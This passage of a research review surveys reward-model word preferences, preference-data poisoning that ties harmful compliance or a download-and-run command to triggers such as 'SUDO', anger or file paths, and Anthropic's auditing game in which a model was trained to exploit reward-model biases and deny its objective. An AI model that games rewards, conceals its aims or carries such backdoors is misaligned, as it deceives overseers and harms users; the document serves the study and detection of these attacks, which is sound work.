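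A simple detector did somewhat better at pointing to the trigger than at picking out the prompts that contained it. It samples 512 answers to a prompt and tests whether their internal representations fall into two clusters, one with higher rewards than the other. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the planted policy and two for an ordinary one. Only 44 per cent of the flagged prompts contained the trigger, but "can you" was the most common two-word phrase among them.

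Hahm and colleagues leave open whether alignment tampering happens in ordinary training. Their main policy had an unusually large gap between its good and bad answers, and no developer would knowingly start from a model that gives harmful orders about half the time. The result with a weak link between word choice and answer quality is more relevant to practice, because in any large set of answers some words will probably be slightly more common in the better ones.

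### The same recipe with propaganda, brands and goals

Researchers seldom plant a keyword and a more serious bias in the same way, so it is hard to tell whether results for one apply to the other. Hahm and colleagues did this with the keyword "AI" and nine other biases. Three are propaganda for sexism, populism or militarism, three promote Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike, and three are instrumental goals, meaning intermediate aims that would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. Each bias replaced "AI" in the good answers, and the rest of the training procedure stayed the same.

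| Planted content | Only the chosen answer has it | Only the rejected answer has it |
|---|---|---|
| The word "AI" | 41.2% | 0.1% |
| Brands (three) | 37.0–39.1% | 0.02–0.2% |
| Propaganda (three) | 38.0–41.6% | 0.2–1.1% |
| Instrumental goals (three) | 31.8–43.4% | 0.1–1.5% |

The preference pairs were about as lopsided for the richer biases as for the keyword, and best-of-N sampling amplified all nine. This makes sense because the labels do not record whether the winner mentioned AI, praised Nike or argued against being switched off. The keyword was a good stand-in for how a preference gets through the feedback process and grows.

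Hahm and colleagues tested the nine biases only with best-of-N sampling, so the comparison leaves open whether PPO or DPO would have raised their rates to 100 per cent. They detected brands by searching for the name, as with "AI", but used a language model to identify propaganda and instrumental goals, so some of the measured rates depend on that model's classifications.

The rater might also treat the keyword "AI" and sexist propaganda differently when the gap in quality is small. GPT-4.1 was supposed to reward harmlessness, yet answers with sexist propaganda won easily, presumably because the alternatives told users to do something dangerous. If both answers were decent, a rater might well reject the sexist one and overlook a stray "AI". The tests with a weak link and with no link used only the keyword, so they can't show whether this would happen.

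The "goals" are also thinly defined. An answer counts as self-preserving if the model talks about wanting to stay in operation and stresses how useful it is. It counts as resource acquisition if the model asks for more information or resources, and as cognitive enhancement if, for example, the model asks the user for feedback. A helpful assistant might make either kind of request. None of the tests gave the policy a chance to act on these aims, for example by avoiding a shutdown. They show that a tic about self-preservation spreads as easily as a tic about a word, but not how an objective would behave.

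### Words that people and reward models favour

In ordinary training, the preference for a word may come from the people who rate the answers. Language models overuse certain words, most famously "delve". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) tested Llama models and found results consistent with human feedback contributing to the overuse, although "delve" itself might be an exception. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which human evaluators favoured the overused words. It suggests that raters may skim unfamiliar text and treat certain words as a sign of quality. If so, raters supply the link between word and quality that Hahm and colleagues had to build into their policy. Another possibility is that many raters are young and prefer words already becoming more popular.

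Reward models also have word preferences that nobody appears to have chosen. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tried every token (a unit of text such as a word, part of a word or a symbol) in each model's vocabulary, which contained roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

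A two-billion-parameter reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 gave its top score, 4.56, to "LOVE". It gave 4.22 to "sonder", a word that the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own, and ranked it above every version of "hope" and "joy". A reward model from the same developer, built on Meta's Llama 3.2, ranked "freedom" first. The models also tended to score common words higher. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive or negative each word is, the effect remained significant in five of the ten models for this question, in two for a question about the best thing ever, and in eight for one about the worst.

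Some of these preferences are harmful. Both models ranked terms for minority groups near the bottom as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues suggest that such terms appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected answers in the training data, and that the models therefore learned to give the words themselves low scores. However, these scores are for single tokens, and a word's score as a complete answer may differ from what it would add to the score of a paragraph, which is what matters when a policy is trained on longer answers.

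Other word preferences seem to come from the language model the grader is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading reward models with 54 versions of such questions. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma models had on average five about relationships and none about achievement, while the Llama models had 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement. The difference held even when the preference data and training procedure were identical, and it was already present in the language models before any preference training.

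To compare the underlying language models directly, the same team needed a measure of which words one model favours more than another. The DPO formula suggests the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities, but this produces huge values for junk tokens that neither model would ever write. The team weighted the ratio by the average probability:

score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to a word. To check the measure, the team planted a preference by finetuning a Gemma model to use ten words associated with authority more often. The score recovered those words better than any alternative the team tried. The team then applied the score to models with no planted preference. In all 21 pairings of a Llama with a Gemma model, "freedom" leaned more towards Llama than "love" did. The planted words served to calibrate the measure,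 as the first section described. This worked, probably because the natural preference was also for individual words.

### Phrases, spaces and style

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searches for preferences without a fixed list of words. It tests Skywork-V2-8B, which led a standard ranking of reward models at the time. A language model reads sampled answers with their rewards and proposes features that might raise the score. Other models then rewrite answers to add or remove each feature, changing as little else as possible. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the average reward but makes Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a second judge, less likely to prefer the answer. The search keeps the most promising features, generates variations on them and repeats.

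The search produced 17 candidates in seven of 20 subject areas, and ten of them passed the final statistical test for both the reward model and the judge. The candidates included ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!" and putting three spaces between words when answering questions about the assistant's political opinions. The triple spacing is about as arbitrary as any planted preference. It was found almost by luck, after a typo in one sampled answer led to tests of spelling mistakes, then repeated words, then extra spaces. On the training prompts, triple spacing raised the reward by 0.41 on average, but Claude preferred the spaced-out answer only 3 per cent of the time.

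A follow-up test on the same reward model found that, for questions about events that never happened, adding plausible false details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 2.52 gives a 93 per cent chance of being preferred, compared with 60 per cent for a lead of 0.41. The search had identified only part of this pattern, a preference for invented quotations from officials, and Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy wrote the broader description by hand. An auditor who stopped at the quotations would have been correct but missed the larger problem. Tests with planted words do not check for this kind of error, because there is no broader preference behind the word to miss.

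Most preferences that audits find are broader than a word or phrase. *BiasReducer* (2026) groups those found in earlier research into seven kinds: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of answers scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and identified six features that a policy might exploit, including some that make an answer look more complete or professional without making it better.

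Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, traced some of these preferences to the training data. They rewrote answers to be longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, and compared the models' choices with those of people. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. In a sample of the data used to train the reward models, when only one of two answers was formatted as a list, people had chosen the list 65.5 per cent of the time. For technical jargon the figure was only 54.4 per cent, yet the reward models disagreed with people about jargon more than half the time. A slight imbalance in the labels may therefore produce a strong preference. However, the human comparison used only 100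 pairs for each feature.

Developers can overcorrect for a preference they know about. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers to maths problems. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five models tested also penalised expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with one, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

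Fein and colleagues then tried to remove each preference from inside the reward models. They averaged each model's internal activations over answers with a feature and over answers without it, took the difference as a direction, and deleted that direction from the activations. This reduced the preferences about length, uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list, with almost no loss of general accuracy. It did not work for sycophancy. Even on questions they could otherwise answer correctly, the five models favoured a user's wrong answer between 24 and 63 per cent of the time, and deleting the direction for agreement also made them less likely to favour a user's correct answer. The method also seemed unsuited to a weaker preference for the writing styles of particular language models. A preference for a planted word is probably more like the first three, since the word's presence is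 easy to represent and has little to do with whether an answer is correct. If so, a method that finds or removes planted words could still fail on an unplanted preference such as sycophancy.

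## How does poisoned feedback tie behaviour to a trigger phrase?

The word preferences described so far appear in ordinary answers, where anyone can count them, and in CHERRL they also lowered the policy's test scores. A trigger removes both clues, because answers to prompts without it look normal. Poisoned feedback plants this kind of behaviour in two stages. First, altered preference pairs train the reward model to reverse its preferences when a prompt contains the trigger. Reinforcement learning must then train the policy to follow those reversed preferences, which is the harder step.

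### Ten pairs in a thousand

Suppose a developer has 1,000 preference pairs, each with a safe answer and a harmful one, and the raters chose the safe answer every time. Someone then adds an odd word to ten of the prompts and swaps the labels on those pairs. This changes only 1 per cent of the data, but the other 990 pairs don't contain the word. The altered pairs are therefore the only evidence about which answer is preferred when the word appears, and all ten favour the harmful answer.

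Swapping ten labels without adding a trigger phrase would have almost no effect. The safe answer would still win 990 of 1,000 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula fits those results best when the safe answer leads by 4.6 points, which gives it a 99 per cent chance of winning. Reversing the preference would require swapping more than half the labels.

The reward model does have to learn something more complicated than a word bonus. Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so any points for the trigger alone would cancel out. The model has to learn how the trigger changes the gap between the answers:

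score of safe answer − score of harmful answer = g + h · T

T is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The 990 clean pairs determine g, but only the ten altered pairs affect h, so the clean pairs don't keep h from falling. If g is 2, the preference reverses once h falls below −2.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) calculates how much swapping one preference label changes training. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the swap shifts the training gradient (the direction and size of the next update) by exactly the difference between the two answers' features. This shift doesn't depend on what the model has already learned, so the shifts from multiple swapped labels add up. Large reward models are more complex, so the result is only a guide to how they behave.

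Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) compared altered preference pairs with and without a trigger in DPO training (*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*). The pairs with a trigger had much more effect, even when the team picked them at random and picked the pairs without a trigger for their influence on training.

### From the reward model to the policy

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, by Rando and Tramèr, is the founding study of this kind of poisoning. They took the roughly 42,500 pairs in HH-RLHF that people had rated for harmlessness, added "SUDO" to the end of some prompts and swapped the labels on those pairs. They trained reward models on the altered data and tested them on about 2,200 new pairs, with and without the trigger. The table shows how often a reward model with seven billion parameters scored the safer answer higher.

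| Altered pairs | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Altering 212 pairs, or 0.5 per cent, was enough to make the reward model score the harmful answer higher more than half the time. A model that reversed all its normal judgements would be about 27 per cent accurate, so with 5 per cent of pairs altered, the reversal was almost complete. Accuracy without the trigger never fell, so an ordinary test of the reward model would have shown nothing wrong. Six other trigger strings, including a single dollar sign, worked about as well.

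The policy needed about ten times as much poisoned feedback as the reward model before the backdoor appeared. Rando and Tramèr trained policies with PPO against the poisoned reward models and collected answers to 224 test prompts, with and without "SUDO". They then deleted the trigger, so that it could not affect the score, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. With 4 per cent of the feedback poisoned, the published sample answers to triggered prompts still did not comply. The backdoor appeared at 5 per cent, in policies with both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and grew stronger at 10 per cent.

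One likely reason is that whoever alters the pairs controls the prompts and labels but not what the policy writes. As with the word bonuses, the policy must first produce the rewarded behaviour by chance. Suppose it answers a triggered prompt harmfully once in 100 attempts. If 0.5 per cent of the prompts contain the trigger, one pass through the full set of prompts yields about two rewarded harmful answers. At 5 per cent it yields about 21, and the reward model also favours them more strongly. Rando and Tramèr suggest that, because human raters often disagree, a training method that copes with noisy labels may also cope with a few malicious ones. They did not test the two explanations separately.

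Rando and Tramèr also ran PPO for two passes instead of one. With 3 per cent of pairs altered, the second pass made the backdoor appear, but it was weaker than the one from a single pass at 5 per cent. The two-pass run included about 2,550 triggered prompts, against 2,130 in the single-pass run, so they infer that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. But the reward model was also weaker at 3 per cent, as the table shows, so the comparison doesn't establish this.

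When Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned randomly chosen pairs in DPO, they also had to alter about 4 or 5 per cent of the data, even though DPO has no separate reward model. They needed far fewer pairs when they chose ones that had a large influence on training. After five passes through the data, altering 0.5 per cent chosen this way led to answers that GPT-4 rated 3.42 out of 5 for harmfulness, against 3.43 for 4 per cent chosen at random. Choosing the most harmful pairs had helped Rando and Tramèr little when they poisoned reward models. Training in two stages may therefore reduce the benefit of choosing pairs carefully, although the two studies chose them in different ways.

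Even under DPO, a model can learn to prefer an answer without learning to write it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10 per cent of the preference pairs, and both models tested came to prefer the planted answer in nearly all of those pairs. On new prompts, they produced the planted behaviour much less reliably. This is probably because DPO rewards only the gap in likelihood between the two answers, which the model can widen by making the rejected answer less likely while the chosen one remains rare.

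### Longer answers to "How" questions

A planted effect can also be fairly harmless. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a method called RankPoison to make a model give longer answers to questions beginning with "How". They added nothing to the prompts and only swapped the labels on 5 per cent of the pairs, choosing "How" questions where the longer answer had lost. The table compares a seven-billion-parameter Llama model trained on clean feedback with one trained on the poisoned feedback.

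| Measure | "How" questions, clean → poisoned | Other prompts, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model prefers the longer answer | 33% → 65% | 44% → 44% |
| Average length of the policy's answers, in tokens | 65 → 81 | 62 → 71 |
| Harmful answers | 1.9% → 2.6% | 8.5% → 14.3% |

The reward model learned almost perfectly to prefer longer answers only for "How" questions, but the policy learned this condition less well. Its answers to other prompts also became longer, by more than half as much as its answers to "How" questions. The reward model had no new preference for length on those other prompts, so the extra length must have spread during reinforcement learning. The policy also gave more harmful answers to them, so even a target as mild as longer answers had a significant side effect.

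In another test, without a trigger, the team swapped labels to favour answers with exclamation marks. The marks then appeared in 76 per cent of the policy's answers, compared with 1.7 per cent after clean training.

### A trigger that only the judge sees

In *BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the poisoned model is a judge that scores answers from 1 to 5. The trigger is a single meaningless token that the favoured party's model always includes in its answers. When the token appeared in 1 per cent of the judge's training examples, that party's average score rose from 1.4 to 4.6, and the judge gave top marks 81 per cent of the time.

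This result required full control of the judge's training data. With less control the effect was smaller, even when the token was in 10 per cent of the examples. In the weakest version, Tong and colleagues added the token only to answers that already had top marks. The average score rose from 1.3 to 2.3, and the judge almost never gave a 5. The average reached 3.0 when they added the token to random examples and changed those scores to 5, and 4.9 when they did this only to examples with lower scores.

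All three versions had the same share of poisoned data but differed in how well the token explained the scores. If an answer deserved a 5 anyway, the judge could learn to predict the score from the answer's quality and ignore the token, but if a poor answer received a 5, the token was the only visible reason. Similarly, ten altered pairs in a thousand can be enough to tie behaviour to a trigger phrase, because nothing else in the data explains why the harmful answers won.

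Tong and colleagues did not train a policy against the poisoned judge, which would have worked much like the word bonuses in CHERRL.

### Anger as a trigger

A trigger can be a tone rather than a fixed string. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models to comply with violent requests when the user sounded angry. They generated more than 5,000 angry sentences on subjects from sport to family disputes, added some of them to violent prompts in the preference data, and swapped the preference labels for those prompts. They then tested the models with angry sentences not used in training.

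| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with DPO | Harmful answers with trained trigger | Harmful answers with new angry sentences |
|---|---|---|
| "SUDO", 1% of data altered | 71% | 48% |
| 100 angry sentences, 1% altered | 69% | 72% |
| "SUDO", 10% altered | 87% | 51% |
| 2,000 angry sentences, 10% altered | 86% | 86% |

The models trained on angry sentences responded to new angry sentences about as often as to those they had seen. They also responded to angry sentences on subjects that the training set had not covered. They had learned to recognise a kind of content, so a search for one exact string would miss the trigger.

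The "SUDO" rows are a useful control because those models were not trained to treat anger as a trigger. They still gave harmful answers to about half of the angry violent requests, perhaps because their safety training was weak or because the "SUDO" training affected violent requests in general. Therefore, only the difference between the rows, 24 points at 1 per cent and 35 at 10 per cent, is good evidence of a backdoor tied to anger.

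Dutta and colleagues also tested PPO, with 1 per cent of the data altered. A two-billion-parameter Gemma model gave harmful answers to 57 per cent of violent requests with new angry sentences, compared with 42 per cent for its "SUDO" counterpart. The poisoning therefore had some effect on the policy well below Rando and Tramèr's 5 per cent, but the studies used different models and measures, and Dutta and colleagues altered only violent requests. Rando and Tramèr had also found that a narrower backdoor needs less poisoned data. When they altered only prompts about murder, 3 per cent was enough, but the behaviour spread little to other topics.

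### How much poison, and does model size matter?

A threshold such as 5 per cent may be nothing more than the point where a steep curve becomes visible. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, used poisoned preference pairs to make models mention a brand or political subject after a trigger, and varied the share of altered pairs from 0.01 to 5 per cent. For mentions of Tesla by Llama 3 8B, their results fit the formula

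log(frequency) = 143 · (share of altered pairs) − 7.4

Each extra percentage point of altered pairs multiplies the frequency of the behaviour by about four. The formula predicts the behaviour in 0.3 per cent of answers when 1 per cent of the pairs are altered, 4.5 per cent when 3 per cent are altered, and 79 per cent when 5 per cent are altered. A researcher who tested only a few values might report that the backdoor emerged suddenly.

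The choice of phrase can matter just as much. With 3 per cent of pairs altered, "SUDO" raised this model's Tesla mentions by 97 percentage points, while "What do you think?" raised them by 6 and "please" by 7. Fu and colleagues observe that phrases that don't fit their context tend to work better. An everyday word such as "please" also appears in prompts whose pairs were not altered, so the model learns about it from clean examples as well as poisoned ones.

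It is also unclear whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters. Fu and colleagues used a dataset of fixed size, so the two rose together. In supervised finetuning, the number seems to matter more. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs that trained a four-billion-parameter model to make hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when 750 examples made up 49 per cent of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples, regardless of how much clean data there was. The clean data kept the behaviour conditional on the trigger.

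Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more clean text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents made the model write gibberish after the trigger, while 100 did not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns such a model into an assistant.

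Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, trained models of three sizes, and made each a command-line agent using clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and the planted behaviour was a fixed command that downloads and runs a script. They gave each test prompt to the agent 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once. The attack succeeded on 13 per cent of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52 per cent for the 1.7-billion model and 93 per cent for the four-billion model. All three had trained on the same amount of text, so the larger models were more susceptible to the same amount of poisoned text.

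Other results on size point in different directions:

- *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found larger models more susceptible to poisoned finetuning on average, but the Gemma 2 family probably went the other way.
- *Phantom Transfer* (2026) planted favourable attitudes to public figures and shifted more of them in a 27-billion-parameter model than in models with 12 or four billion.
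- In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), instruction tuning removed more of the poison's effect from larger models. The smallest, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of it, and the two largest, with 0.7 and 1.3 billion, kept less than 15 per cent.

The last result may differ from Hu and colleagues' because the propaganda had no trigger. It made a model favour one entity in all circumstances, and ordinary instruction data can correct a bias that is always present. Training on clean data without the trigger does little to change how a model behaves when the trigger appears.

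For poisoned preference data, model size has no consistent effect, so a threshold measured on one model does not reliably predict the threshold for another. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In Fu and colleagues' tests with four brands and political subjects, the average rise in mentions among Qwen 2.5 models went from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. In the Yi 1.5 family, it fell from 2.3 points at 6 billion to 0.7 at 9 billion. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned 2 per cent of the preference data for models that also process images, and found a 2-billion-parameter model more vulnerable on one task and an 8-billion-parameter model more vulnerable on another.

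### A reflex or an aim?

A backdoor resembles a hidden objective in that ordinary tests miss it. Hu and colleagues' poisoned four-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3 for a clean model. But a hidden behaviour may serve no aim and be only a conditional reflex, a learned link between a situation and a kind of response. To help tell a reflex from an aim, researchers can check whether the behaviour extends to new prompts, whether it serves a purpose, and whether the model finds another way when the usual one fails.

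Planted behaviours often extend to new prompts. The trigger "SUDO" worked on requests and topics that the poisoned data had not covered. Rando and Tramèr credit reinforcement learning for this, since the behaviour did not extend to new prompts in policies trained on the same data with SFT alone. But reinforcement learning is not required, because Souly and colleagues used SFT to plant a similar trigger in Llama 3.1 8B, and it worked on held-out questions.

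Fu and colleagues found a more abstract kind of extension. Following an earlier experiment, Sleeper Agents, they put a year in every prompt. They poisoned the preference data for 2024 and 2025 but left the data for 2022 and 2023 clean. The other years appeared only in the test. The table shows a separate reward model's helpfulness scores for Llama 3 8B's answers.

| Year in prompt | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
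|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training | no | no | clean | clean | poisoned | poisoned | no | no |
| Helpfulness | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 27.5 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 32.1 |

The model had learned something close to "2024 or later", and version numbers gave a similar result. Fu and colleagues call this a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue something else afterwards, but the evidence doesn't go that far. The altered pairs directly rewarded unhelpful answers for the later years, so the model needed only a reflex with a broad or abstract condition. It didn't need to work out when training would end or have a goal for afterwards.

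These policies show even less sign of a purpose. After "SUDO", the policy helps with whatever the user requests, so any purpose is the user's. Producing gibberish doesn't serve anyone's purpose. Longer answers earned the RankPoison policy a higher reward on "How" questions, but the policy also wrote longer answers to other prompts, where the reward model had no new preference for length. A policy that was accurately pursuing reward would not have done that. Writing longer answers to other prompts looks more like a habit, although a poorly learned aim could also produce it.

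None of these studies tested whether a model would find another way. Hu and colleagues' agents come closest to allowing such a test, because they act on a computer and their planted behaviour is more than imitation. Some of the poisoned documents only stated in ordinary prose that certain paths call for the command. In most configurations, this worked better than sample conversations in which an assistant used the command. The agents then applied the rule to paths that had not appeared in the poisoned text, so they may have learned something like a belief about what the situation requires.

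A researcher could block the download command and watch what such an agent does next. If the agent had only a reflex, it would issue the command, receive an error and return to the user's task, whereas if it aimed to run the script, it might look for another tool to fetch it. Hu and colleagues' measure could not have detected this difference, because it counted a run as a success only if the original command appeared.

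## Can arbitrary preferences add up to a general hidden objective?

Several unrelated preferences can help distinguish a habit from an aim, as in the earlier example of a policy rewarded for rivers and proverbs but not for thimbles. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* is based on this idea and makes the best case for treating arbitrary preferences as a stand-in for a general hidden objective.

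### Fifty-two invented biases

Anthropic's researchers made up 52 errors that reward models might make. One is a taste for chocolate in recipes of every kind, omelettes included. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the experiment with a public model and quote several others:

- Python code scores higher when its variable names look like "userName", although Python programmers normally write "user_name".
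- Answers about sport score higher when they ask which teams the user supports.
- Answers about health score lower when they advise the user to see a doctor.

The original model was Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers first finetuned it on invented documents that present the biases as real and refer to a fictional Oxford study. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, using SFT on answers written under special instructions, followed by reinforcement learning. They left the other five out of this stage to use as a test.

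The resulting model freely admitted that it was trying to get a high score from the reward model. This would have made the audit too easy, so the researchers also trained it never to reveal the reasons for its behaviour. One of the 52 biases helped with this. According to the documents, reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit flaws in training may have shaped a model's behaviour, so a model pursuing a high score has a reason to hide that objective.

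### Obeying a bias that nobody rewarded

After training, the model exploited the held-out biases too. Forty-seven separate habits would not explain this, since a habit of writing "userName" gives a model no reason to ask about cricket teams. Anthropic argues that nothing connects the 52 behaviours except the model's knowledge that reward models score them highly. If so, that knowledge must explain why the model exploits biases it was never rewarded for exploiting.

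However, a model that has read thousands of pages linking recipes with chocolate may mention chocolate more often for that reason alone. The evidence for an aim is therefore that the model shows the held-out biases more often after researchers reward the others. Sheshadri and colleagues measured this in a replication that used the same documents and the larger open model Llama 3.3 70B. After every stage of training, they tested five trained biases and the five held-out ones, with 100 prompts for each. Rewarding the trained biases made the model exploit both groups more often.

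They got this result with DPO instead of the original's SFT and reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers after being told to maximise the reward model's score and two without that instruction. A classifier counted how many relevant biases each answer exploited, and the team paired the two answers with the highest counts with the two with the lowest.

When the team instead used SFT on the high-scoring answers alone, the model exploited the trained biases more but the held-out ones less than it had after reading the documents. They suggest that the filter missed some unwanted examples. Suppose chocolate is a held-out bias and a recipe without chocolate remains in the data. SFT teaches the model to write recipes like that one. In DPO, the rejected answer probably lacks chocolate too, so the pair doesn't teach the model to avoid chocolate, and the other differences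 between the two answers still teach it that exploiting biases is better than not exploiting them.

The two methods started from the same documents and high-scoring answers, but only one produced behaviour that spread beyond the trained biases. The other produced something like a list of habits. An auditor who tested only the trained biases could have mistaken those habits for the broader behaviour.

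The 52 behaviours all come from the same set of documents, so the model might instead have learned to act out whatever those documents describe, without caring about reward models. A further test addresses this by introducing new biases in the prompt. The model reads several news articles, one of which reveals that a reward model prefers a feature such as bullet points, and then answers a question about a different article. In the control versions, the same preference belongs to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. A model that adopts any preference it reads about should use bullet points equally often in all versions, while a model that cares about reward models should use them more when the preference is a reward model's.

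For Haiku, the difference between the reward model and the other parties grew by 11 percentage points over training. For Llama, it grew only slightly, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude from the held-out biases that their Llama model has internalised the objective of pleasing reward models. But its weak result on new biases means it may have learned little more than to exploit the biases in its documents. The evidence for a general aim is better for Haiku, the original model, but even with an 11-point increase, much of its behaviour could be imitation.

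### The blind audit

Anthropic then gave the Haiku model to four teams of researchers who did not know how it had been trained. Three also received a representative sample of the training data. After a period of open investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours. It then had to explain the behaviour's cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behaviour to systematic errors in reward models and identify the full set of biases.

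In ordinary conversation, the teams found plenty of odd behaviour, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, but the model explained that chocolate added depth of flavour. When asked to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Some auditors wrote the opening of the model's answer, wording it as private thoughts about what not to mention. The model sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.

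Three teams succeeded, all by finding the small part of the training data that described the biases. They could then get the whole list by reading the documents or by asking the model what it knew about reward model biases. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helps, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison.

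The quickest team needed 90 minutes of one researcher's time. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features it activated. One was also strongly active on training documents about reward model biases.

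Anthropic later found that simply searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence worked as well as this method, which had at first looked like a way to extract a secret from the model. The sentence and the documents are both about AI systems misbehaving, so a search engine could match them without access to the model.

In a harder test, Anthropic searched the data for text similar to the model's chocolate omelette recipe and found only more recipes. The sparse autoencoder showed that features for reward model biases were active alongside features for food while the model wrote the recipe. Turning the bias features on and off showed that they were partly responsible for the chocolate. This is much better evidence of an aim than finding the documents, because it connects a belief about reward models to what the model wrote. But the auditors already knew what a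 suspicious feature looked like, since the documents had given the model a clear and unusual concept to represent.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave similar investigations to AI agents. An agent that could chat with the model, search data and use interpretability tools solved the original auditing game in 13 per cent of attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42 per cent. The best runs found all 52 behaviours, so agents can recover even a long list without human auditors.

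### Questioning a model trained to deny it

The Llama replication concealed its objective better than the original model did. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude to generate conversations that might elicit a confession, then used DPO to favour answers that did not reveal the objective. Before this stage, the model's answers attributed its documentary recommendations to reward model biases. Afterwards, they described the recommendations as helpful suggestions. The model's confession rate across 100 automated conversations fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner had information about the biases or could write the start of the model's answer.

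Two indirect methods that had worked on Haiku also failed on Llama after its secrecy training, with success rates close to zero. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's side of the conversation, which secrecy training may not cover. This had revealed information about reward model biases in 1.2 per cent of Haiku's samples. In third person sampling, the model completes a text about why "the assistant" behaves strangely, which had worked on Haiku 11.4 per cent of the time. A blind audit of this version of Llama might therefore have gone differently, but nobody ran one.

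Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that became active when the model exploited several different biases, including unnecessary decimal places, film recommendations and appeals to vote. They used a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary Llama, whereas Anthropic's was also trained on the documents about biases. The feature was also active on those documents' references to the Oxford study. This suggests that one mechanism may connect the behaviours. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the replication does not report whether switching it off stops the behaviour.

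In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) got much more information out of the same model by training a second "honest persona" in a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off. After the ordinary model answers a question, the researchers switch on the extra weights and prompt the persona to review the answer for misconduct. The persona's training examples covered problems such as made-up statistics and jailbreaks, and contained none of the 52 biases.

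| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model without the persona | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Honest persona, no training on reward hacking or related topics | 96.3% | 95.6% |

Ordinary Llama flagged nearly half of the biased answers, so many of them must simply look odd, although Dietz and colleagues say that outsiders can't detect the biases from the answers alone. The persona flagged about twice as many and sometimes named the cause, writing in one case that "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically".

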